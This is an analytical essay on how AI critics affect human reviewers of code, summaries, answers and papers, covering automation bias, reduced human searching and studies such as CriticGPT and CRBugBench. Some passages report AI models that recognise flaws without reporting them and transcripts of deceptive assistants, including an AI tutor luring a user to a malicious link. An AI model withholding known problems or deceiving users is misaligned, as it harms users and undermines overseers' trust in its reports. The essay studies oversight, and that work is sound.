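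The type of work probably matters too. In the dot experiments, people could judge the whole image at a glance, so they saved almost no effort by trusting the aid. Reviewing a long program is mostly searching, and reviewers can take a critic's silence as a reason to skip the most tedious part. The same engineer might well dispute valid critiques and also neglect code the critic didn't flag.

That combination can cancel the benefit of even a good critic. Suppose the reviewer adopts only 60% of the strong critic's correct critiques, and their own hit rate falls from 60% to 30%. They would then catch about 59 flaws in 100, one fewer than they would catch alone. A team that noticed only the rejected critiques might tell its reviewers to trust the critic more, which could make the neglect worse.

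### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

In research on alarms, compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means doing nothing when there is no alarm. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance should depend on how often nothing is wrong when there is no alarm.

| | Weak critic | Strong critic |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques that are correct | 20% | 28% |
| Unflagged items that are sound | 93% | 96% |
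| Flaws that the critic doesn't flag | 55% | 30% |

People seem to adjust their checking to the reliability of both alarms and silence. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from earlier experiments and found that people complied with alarms without checking more often when alarms were more often correct, and relied on silence without checking more often when silence was more often correct. Checking fell more steeply as silence became more reliable than as alarms did, though the difference was only marginally significant.

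If reviewers behave in the same way, they will check the weak critic's critiques carefully but be tempted to trust its silence. The critic misses more than half of all flaws, yet 93% of the items it doesn't criticize are sound, because most items are sound to begin with. A poor critic's silence will look even more trustworthy when flaws are rarer. If only 1% of items were flawed, more than 99% of the items it didn't criticize would be sound.

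In Schuler's own experiments, people looked for threats in images while also steering a cursor, and they adjusted their behaviour as they learned from trial to trial whether the aid had been right. Code reviewers rarely get feedback that quickly. They usually find out within minutes that a critique was false, but a flaw that both they and the critic missed may not show up for months, if ever. Reviewers will therefore probably learn to distrust a critic that raises false alarms much faster than one that misses flaws.

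Schuler also found that people accepted some loss of accuracy in spotting threats to give more attention to steering. Some complacency may likewise be deliberate when reviewers have other work to do. Whether it is a good choice depends on how much harm the missed flaws do, and the reviewer who saves time is often not the person harmed.

### Do false alarms or misses do more damage?

False alarms have generally been a bigger problem than misses in comparisons of alarm systems, according to *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015). For example, a flight simulation in Rein and colleagues' analysis tested two aids that were both right 60% of the time. One caught every problem but raised an alarm on 80% of normal events, and people who used it did more than two standard deviations worse than people with no aid. The other never raised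 a false alarm but missed 80% of problems, and people who used it did anywhere from one standard deviation worse to slightly better than people with no aid.

The evidence is mixed. In the drone simulations, the aids did about the same harm whether they tended towards false alarms or misses. Wickens and Colcombe's student pilots did better with the alarm that had more false alarms and fewer misses.

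Unlike a simple alarm, a critique also gives the reviewer a specific claim to believe. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied this kind of advice in a simulated industrial process. An aid diagnosed faults perfectly for several trials, then either gave a wrong diagnosis or disappeared. The wrong diagnosis reduced people's accuracy much more than the missing one, which mainly slowed them down. But people presumably noticed when the aid disappeared. A reviewer can't tell from a critic's silence whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find, so the experiment probably understates the danger of silence.

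A critique that objects to the wrong part of a flawed item is both a false alarm and a miss, and the mammogram experiments suggest that it combines the dangers of both. When software marked the wrong place on a mammogram that contained a cancer, film readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study missed 47% of the cancers, while readers without software missed 34% of the same ones. In Kunar and colleagues' experiments with rare cancers, misplaced boxes raised the miss rate from 10.2% to 14.8% in the easier task and from 20.0% to 24.4% in the harder one. The running example leaves this case out, so it may make a critic that often makes this mistake look better than it is.

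## What have experiments with assisted code review found?

Much of the evidence so far on how people respond to a fallible aid comes from studies of alarms, mammograms and coloured dots. Two studies from 2024 tested how an AI critic affects programmers' code reviews. In one, programmers with the critic wrote more complete reviews than those without it. In the other, programmers with the critic found no more of the planted problems than those without it, although the critic had pointed out many of them.

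### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Researchers can score a review only if they know what is wrong with the code, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function should have created several separate lists, but the altered version returned the same list several times, so editing one would change them all. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also had to run an AI critic on the code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly.

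A second set of code contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had noticed. These were easier to find and less severe than the planted bugs. Neither set allows a neutral comparison between people and CriticGPT. Contractors chose the planted bugs partly because a critic sometimes missed them, but CriticGPT also had an advantage on these bugs because it had trained mostly on bugs of this kind. The natural bugs give people an advantage because a person had already caught every one.

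The reviewers came from the pool of contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They could run the code and consult manuals. Reviewers with an AI critic started with a form that already contained the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing where each came from. They scored whether each critique included the known bug, missed any severe problem, and contained nitpicks or made-up problems.

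CriticGPT also outperformed unaided people on the natural bugs, where raters preferred its critiques to theirs 63% of the time. Raters preferred the critiques of people working with CriticGPT to those of unaided people 60% of the time. These human-critic teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone and much more comprehensive than unaided people. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than unaided people.

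The reviewers seem to have mostly filtered CriticGPT's output, which mainly improved precision. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. If they had searched for bugs as well as they did alone, they should have found some that CriticGPT missed, and the team should have been more comprehensive than CriticGPT. Perhaps they searched less, or perhaps they deleted about as many correct comments as they added.

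McAleese and colleagues think unaided contractors did badly mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard. Some of the gain from the critic may therefore come from longer reviews, and a team might get that part without a critic by asking its reviewers to list more suspected problems.

The study also lacks some of the figures that the running example needs. Every program in both test sets had a known bug, so there was no correct code for reviewers to reject by mistake. The scores measure what people wrote, not whether they would have accepted the code.

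McAleese and colleagues measured decisions in a separate experiment. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, and the researchers suspect that a critic with a single attempt couldn't find the bugs in the wrong solutions.

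### Trading bugs caught against false claims

CriticGPT's developers could adjust how readily it objected without retraining it. A critique consists of comments, each attached to a quoted passage of code. Their search method forces the model to begin a new quotation, even where it might have stopped, and samples four ways of continuing. A reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how contractors would rate a critique, scores the four, and the search keeps the best two. It then forces a further quotation on each of those. One round with four candidates and three rounds with eight give 28 critiques in all. The search picks the one with the highest value of:

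reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a reward model scores a critique with two comments at 2.0 and one with four comments at 1.6. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, 2.2 to 2.0. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, 2.8 to 2.6. The long critique may identify a bug that the short one missed, but the reward model scored it lower before the bonus was added.

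McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two to five comments. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The human-critic team made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone would make at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

Nobody knows which setting helps reviewers most. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would require collecting separate training data at each setting, which would cost too much. They used an average of four comments for their main results, but OpenAI later prioritized precision in its deployed reviewer.

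### Did CriticGPT make people four times as good at finding overlooked problems?

In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

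The 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, while the 24% covers only those that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided second contractor would have marked down. Then 24% of the flagged answers would get poor ratings even if reading the critiques changed nobody's mind. McAleese and colleagues don't report the share that CriticGPT flagged, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from which answers it flagged.

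Some of the 24% may also be mistakes. The reviewer in the running example adopts 90% of correct critiques and 20% of false ones. If only 5% of a critic's critiques were correct, that reviewer would still adopt about 24% of them, and most of those adopted would be false. There is no reason to think CriticGPT was that bad, but we can't rule it out from the acceptance figure alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing problems a model invented.

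A better test would give second contractors the same flagged answers, half of them with the critique and half without, and have someone else determine which ratings were right. The existing result supports using the critic more modestly, to choose which finished work to check again. If the contractors were mostly right, a second check finds a serious problem in about one in four flagged answers, compared with about one in seventeen answers in general.

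### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

The most informative experiment is in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java and Python programs, such as a stopwatch and a noughts-and-crosses game. The researchers had injected 48 issues into these programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, and about a quarter to a third were functional defects.

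The experiment had three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, developers reviewed the code manually. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and could edit, cut or extend it. In the third, they started from a review that covered every injected issue. The researchers had written that review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told developers it was generated automatically.

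| | Manual | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied, average | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept, average | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes taken, average (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
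| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the injected issues on average, yet developers who started from those reviews found no more of the injected issues than developers who started without them. The developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews wrote longer reviews, but the extra content was mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found manually averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, but one of the injected bugs that ChatGPT missed was clearly serious, because it made a function convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

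The line counts suggest why the extra help didn't accumulate across reviewers. A typical assisted review covered about as much code as a manual one, but assisted developers tended to comment on the same places as each other, the ones ChatGPT had marked. For one of the Java programs, three manual reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places that neither of the other two had mentioned, compared with three such issues for three assisted reviewers. A team that gives two engineers the same critic may therefore gain less from the second engineer.

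Assisted reviews also took longer on average than manual ones, even when every supplied comment was correct, although the differences weren't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Shorter reviews therefore can't explain why the assisted developers did no better. Developers' confidence barely differed between conditions, so they gave no sign of knowing whether the help had worked.

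Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews, but 7.1 out of 8.8 is 81%. Both figures could be right if the 89% is the average of the percentages for each review, which gives a review with two comments as much weight as one with fourteen.

Either figure is high compared with other evidence. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) judged about 40% of the additional issues that ChatGPT raised on real code changes to be meaningful. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, found that projects adopted AI suggestions significantly less often than human ones. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 17 professional developers used an AI vulnerability detector on their own production code, and only 18% of its alerts were useful without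 significant problems. The developers in the experiment that produced the higher figures had less reason to be strict, because nobody had to act on the comments they kept.

### How much did the developers' own searching fall?

The formula for the human-decides arrangement gives a rough answer. Developers found 50% of the injected issues alone, and ChatGPT's reviews contained 42%. If developers had kept searching as before and adopted every correct critique, they should have found:

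1 − (1 − 0.50)(1 − 0.42) = 71%

If they adopted only 81% of the correct critiques, they should have found 67%, but they actually found 50%. By the break-even formula used for complacency, their own hit rate must have fallen from 50% to about 14% if they adopted every correct critique, or to 24% if they adopted 81%. The 14% figure may be closer to the truth, because developers with the complete review kept nearly all of its correct comments.

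This is only an illustration, because it combines an average (42%) with two medians (50%) and applies the acceptance rate for all of ChatGPT's comments to those about injected issues.

It also assumes that ChatGPT and the developers missed issues independently. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, developers who searched as before and adopted every correct critique would have found about 59%. With the same searching, that figure would fall to 50% only if every issue ChatGPT reported was one the developers would have found anyway. Such complete overlap seems unlikely, because in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same code.

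The number of issues gives a second, cruder indication. Developers with ChatGPT's review ended with 11.8 issues, 7.1 of which came from ChatGPT, so they added about 4.7 of their own, compared with the 7.7 that manual reviewers found. Some of that drop is harmless, since developers didn't need to add issues already on the list. They still looked for some issues themselves, but they may have kept making general comments while relying on ChatGPT for the harder problems.

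Chance is another possible explanation, because the experiment was small. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of finding an injected issue were almost identical with and without ChatGPT's review. But the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to about twice the odds. If developers found 50% of the issues without the review, they could have found anywhere from 33% to 66% with it. The true interval is probably wider, because one developer's successes and failures aren't independent. ChatGPT's review could therefore have helped moderately or done real harm. Careful searching would have produced a rate of 67% to 71%, just above the range, so developers probably searched less with the review, but how much less is very uncertain.

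### A review shown upfront or on request

If comments steer reviewers towards particular lines, one remedy is to withhold them until the reviewer asks. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, partly in response to Tufano and colleagues' results. Ten employees at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, each reviewed two real code changes with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The assistant gave a summary and a list of possible problems at the start of one review, and responded only when asked in the other.

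Most participants preferred the review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some would rather ask for help when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One liked the upfront version for small, low-risk changes because the AI could do most of the work.

The experiment measured people's preferences, not how many problems they found, so it can't show which version is better. People may well prefer the version that makes them search less. One participant worried that "maybe I could miss something else" while concentrating on the AI's points, and suggested reviewing the code first and then asking the assistant whether there was anything else. Another guessed that a team that now misses ten issues might miss only two with such a tool.

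### How good are critics now?

GPT-4 is an old model, and critics have improved a great deal since 2024. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. It contains 1,000 code changes, each with one known bug. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the changes went into the projects, and people found the other half afterwards. An AI critic can explore the whole project but isn't told that the change contains a bug.

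The best critic, based on Claude Opus 5, reported the known bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so for 47.7%.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known bug in first comment | 36% | 42% |
| Known bug in top three comments | 47% | 63% |
| Known bug in top five comments | 48% | 72% |
| Comments per change | 2.3 | 6.3 |

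Much of the gain came with longer reviews. If a reviewer reads only the first comment, the newer critic is just 6 points better. Reading everything means checking nearly three times as many comments, which would take about half an hour at five minutes each. CRBugBench counts only whether a critic finds the known bug, so it doesn't measure how much of that time would be wasted. The other comments could be false alarms or real problems that nobody had recorded.

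The critics' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private repositories at one company. If that figure means percentage points and applies to Opus 5, the model's hit rate there would be about 46%, close to that of the weak critic in the running example. Yang and colleagues found that only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the drop in performance. The models' training data may also have included some of the open-source code, but it can't have included the private code.

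CRBugBench also provides a rare estimate of how much an AI critic's misses overlap with those of human reviewers. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. This implies a correlation of about 0.17 between its misses and theirs, well below the average of 0.39 among Kohli's nine AI judges. The true correlation could be higher, because the benchmark can't include bugs that everyone has missed. The two kinds of bug also came from different records, which may account for some of the gap between the two detection rates.

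Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best critic would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the rest. Nobody has tested this estimate. It assumes that reviewers adopt every correct critique and search as thoroughly as they did without a critic. The experiment with 29 developers casts doubt especially on the second assumption.

The best recent figures on false alarms come from much simpler code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models judge short programs against written requirements. The models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. They passed about 1% of buggy programs in both cases. If 10% of programs were buggy, about 65% of the rejections that came with an explanation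 and a fix would be correct, compared with about 15% if 1% were buggy.

Farrag also found that bad test data can make critics look much worse than they are. The original study's scoring treated some faulty programs as correct, so models that had to explain and fix appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs. With the scoring corrected, the rate was 5.9%.

These results depend heavily on the type of task. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested systems on real changes to open-source Python projects. The best systems, which ran on somewhat older models such as GPT-5.2, found only about a third of the known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team could find most of such a critic's comments useful and still have little protection against serious bugs.

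### No controlled test of people with newer critics

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers a critic based on a 2025 or 2026 model and compared them with unaided reviewers on the bugs they find and the sound code they reject. The WirelessCar study used a 2025 model but measured preferences. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited the 2024 experiment with 29 developers as evidence of how AI reviews affect people.

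Two recent experiments tested how people review code labelled as AI-written, though neither gave them a critic that searched for bugs. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision to some code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written made no clear difference. Reviewers who can't follow the code may be equally ready to accept a false critique of it, though the experiment tested only proposed fixes. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, software engineers looked for longer at code labelled as AI-written but reviewed it no more thoroughly.

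Until someone runs the missing experiment, we can only guess how many bugs reviewers would catch with the new critics, using the old human results and the critics' hit rates. Suppose that reviewers find 50% of bugs alone, that they search less when they have a critic, by as much as the reconstruction suggests, and that their misses are independent of the critic's. With a critic that finds 72% of bugs, they would catch between 68% and 76%, a large improvement despite the reduced searching. With one that finds 46%, as might happen on private code, they would catch about 53%, hardly more than the 50% they find alone, and they would also have to deal with its false alarms.

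## What have experiments with assisted review of text and answers found?

Two years before CriticGPT, OpenAI tested AI critics on summaries. Newer studies have covered exam questions, teaching videos, scientific papers and video captions. Few of these tasks have an answer key as clear as a program's tests, so it is often harder to tell whether AI help made people more accurate or only more critical.

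### Finding flaws in summaries

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, contractors had to list as many flaws as they could in summaries that each covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. The summaries came from a model, from people doing their honest best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Some contractors worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the same model, ranked by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

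Contractors given critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were major or critical. With critiques, contractors found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Those figures alone could mean that the critiques just made people more suspicious, because nobody knew how many of the summaries were really flawed.

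The misleading summaries are a better test, because the people who wrote them knew what was wrong with them. In this test, mentioned earlier, critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that people found from 27% to 45%. OpenAI described this gain as about 50% too, although 45% is two-thirds more than 27%. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. The critiques in effect helped people find a quarter of the flaws they missed when working alone, but people still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

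The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the contractors' other objections were valid. They accepted 73% of objections from people working alone and 71% from people with AI critiques. The number of valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Roughly two-thirds of the extra objections were therefore valid. If people had only lowered their criterion for objecting, the extra objections should have been clearly worse than the rest, so the gain is probably real. But every misleading summary had a flaw, so nobody measured how often the AI critiques led people to judge a sound summary flawed.

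The control for time was weak. Contractors had no time limit, and OpenAI told them to take long enough that, at least 90% of the time, they would cover every possible critique. In an earlier version of the experiment, people spent the same amount of time with and without the model's help.

| | Minutes per summary | Flaws listed per summary |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 |
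| Eight critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 |

These averages make it unlikely that the gain came from extra time. However, people stopped when they felt they had finished, so those working alone might have found more if they had kept going. In the main experiment, people with critiques took slightly longer because they had more to write. Giving both groups the same fixed time would have been a fairer test.

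People also seem to have searched less for flaws themselves when they had the model's critiques. Contractors with this help adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted contractors wrote on their own. Their total was only about 50% higher, so they must have written roughly half as many critiques themselves. The 29 developers who reviewed code with ChatGPT's help showed a similar drop.

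### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't report

Saunders and colleagues also found that a model can often tell that a summary is poor without producing a critique that explains why. They had trained the same model to judge summaries and to critique them, which let them compare the two abilities directly.

The model wrote two summaries of the same passage, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they picked the summary that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged how valid and severe each critique was, and the researchers picked the summary with the less damaging critique. The model's ratings led to better choices than its critiques did. This gap was about the same size for small and large models, so there was no sign that it would disappear as models improved.

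The model may have detected flaws that it could not or did not put into words. But it may also have relied on clues unrelated to any particular flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognise a contractor's writing style and infer that this person's summaries were usually worse, in which case it would have no hidden critique to report.

The gap also depended on the task. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, choosing by critiques worked better than choosing by the model's ratings. This may be partly because a judge checked the critiques, so the model could raise low-confidence objections without penalty if they were wrong.

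A critic may therefore have internal signs that something is wrong even when it raises no objection. A team could show reviewers the model's rating as well as its critiques, but a rating alone doesn't give reviewers any reasoning to assess.

### Showing people answers instead of critiques

Some newer studies have given people suggested answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. The tasks included looking up facts, answering questions about long stories, solving graduate-level science problems, and deciding whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted each question twenty times, and the study used its most common answer. More than 420 online workers answered the same questions without help from the study, but they could search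 the internet and use other AI tools.

On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the workers was right 49.9% of the time. The AI was wrong and the workers right on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right about 78% of the time. The best rule that Xu and colleagues tried, which chose between the two by comparing their confidence, was right only 69.3% of the time. On the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the AI's confidence did not help predict whether it was right.

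If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the workers would have been right on about half of the questions the AI got wrong, or 15.5% of all questions. The actual figure was 8.9%, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.29 between the workers' errors and the AI's, compared with about 0.17 for human reviewers and the best critic on CRBugBench. Some of this overlap comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. For example, both scored low on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where the AI got 19.3% and the workers 12.5%.

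Xu and colleagues then selected the questions the AI was least confident about and recruited 46 more workers. These workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own.

| Accuracy on low-confidence questions | Without suggestions | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| 46 questions the AI answered correctly | 43.5% | 60.9% |
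| 76 questions the AI answered wrongly | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All 122 questions, by majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% |

The AI alone scored 37.7% on these questions, so workers with suggestions did about as well as they would have by copying its usual answer. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that relying too much on the AI kept people from correcting its mistakes.

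The evidence for that is only suggestive. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the two gains runs from −2 to 26 points, so the gains may not really differ. Workers did slightly better with suggestions even where the AI was wrong, unlike the film readers who missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them. But the workers had little room to do worse, since they answered only 19.3% of those questions correctly without help.

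The workers adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, workers who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the AI's other suggestion was sometimes correct, while those who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time.

Suggestions also made voting less useful. Without them, a majority vote was 6.8 points more accurate than the average worker, but with them the gain was only 0.2 points, probably because people who had seen the same suggestions made the same mistakes. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews also tended to comment on the same lines.

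### What carries over to critiques?

People can skip the task by copying a suggested answer, but a critique leaves them more to do, because someone who rejects one objection still has to judge the rest of the work. The exact rates at which people copied answers therefore probably don't apply to critiques.

The effort needed to check an answer seems to matter in both cases. Xu and colleagues read through individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by giving someone reading a long story a specific claim to look for. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on tedious questions, where people seemed to use them as a shortcut.

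In a few of the transcripts, the AI's suggestions come closer to critique. In six cases, they led the majority to a correct answer about whether an assistant was behaving suspiciously, and in all six the assistant was deceptive. The suggestions seem to have made people look again at behaviour they would otherwise have dismissed as harmless, as a good critique should. Six cases are too few to tell how often this would work.

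Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts. The AI answered the parts it was confident about, people helped with the others, and the AI assembled a final answer. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate facts, but the majority answer was wrong for all 17 transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants. In one, during a conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The assisting AI split the task into ten parts on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A critic can fail in the same way by making many accurate comments about things that don't matter.

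### Do experts notice when the AI is wrong?

In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience watched twelve teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and explanation for each quality, rated how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own score.

The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points without telling the experts. After removing errors that nobody could confirm from the video alone, they had 26 to analyse. Experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were roughly correct. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They caught 51% of the cases of excessive praise and 40% of the cases of excessive criticism. This might mean that false criticism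 is harder to reject, but there were only 9 cases of excessive praise and 17 of excessive criticism.

Experts revised only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a roughly correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem with the AI's output without acting on it.

But when the AI's score is wrong, an expert who has already scored the video is usually right to keep their own score. Of the 312 ratings that could have moved after experts saw a planted error, only about 11 moved towards the wrong score. Those were 17% of the ratings that experts revised. Experts' reluctance to revise their scores also limits the benefit when the AI is right. They made a helpful revision to 16% of their ratings in those cases, although many of the others may not have needed one.

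On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment. No group scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researcher who decided the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points, instead of 0.14, when measured against the experts' first-round consensus.

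The experts also agreed more with one another after seeing the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues treat this as separate evidence that the help worked, but the experts would also agree more if they all moved towards the same wrong score.

The AI detected at least one error that all twelve experts missed. The narration in a biology video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. One expert said they lacked the knowledge to judge the point. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have detected something the experts overlooked, though some may be ordinary disagreements.

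### How far apart are the acceptance rates?

The reviewer in the running example accepts 90% of correct critiques and 20% of false ones. People in these two studies were much worse at telling correct AI output from incorrect output. The table shows what would happen if the reviewer had the strong critic but accepted its critiques at the rates these people accepted the AI's output. For the teaching videos, any score an expert didn't dispute counts as accepted.

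| Acceptance rates taken from | Correct help accepted | Wrong help accepted | Flaws caught, of 100 | Sound items wrongly blocked, of 900 | False alarms a miss must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 90% | 20% | 85 | 79 | 1.4 |
| Experts scoring videos | 90% | 56% | 85 | 141 | 3.8 |
| Workers shown two answers | 77% | 61% | 82 | 149 | 4.8 |

With the online workers' rates, the reviewer would have a d′ of about 1.87, no better than the 1.90 they have alone. The critic would still help if misses were harmful enough, but the reviewer could get much the same result alone by being more suspicious.

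These comparisons are probably too pessimistic. Experts who didn't dispute a wrong score may not have believed it, and they rarely moved towards it. Some workers would have given the suggested answer anyway. Xu and colleagues also chose questions that were hard for the AI, and its mistakes on those may be harder than usual to spot. Even so, the 20% figure for false critiques looks optimistic for work that people can't check quickly.

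### How often are AI reviewers of scientific papers right?

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured the quality of the critiques themselves. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI reviewers. A criticism counted as correct if it was clear and the problem it described existed. The table shows averages across papers.

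| Reviewer | Correct | Incorrect or unclear | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 7.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 18.1% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 20.9% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important. This comparison may favour the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper and so could leave out doubtful ones, while human reviewers had no limit.

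Precision above 80% is far higher than the strong critic's 28% in the running example, partly because nearly every manuscript has some flaw, while 90% of the example's items are sound.

Even specialists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms, and the two agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. They would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because both accepted most criticisms. If both rejected criticisms equally often, one scientist agreed only about a third of the time when the other called a criticism wrong. The study's preferred measure of agreement is less affected by this imbalance and gives a much more favourable result. But a reviewer who wants to reject false criticisms has to recognise those in particular.

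The scientists spent an average of about seven minutes on each judgment, including reading the papers. This is close to the five minutes per critique in the running example.

The AI reviewers repeated one another more than the human reviewers did. When the study compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two humans. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human raised 26%. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore does little to reduce the variety of its criticisms, but a second or third would add fewer new points.

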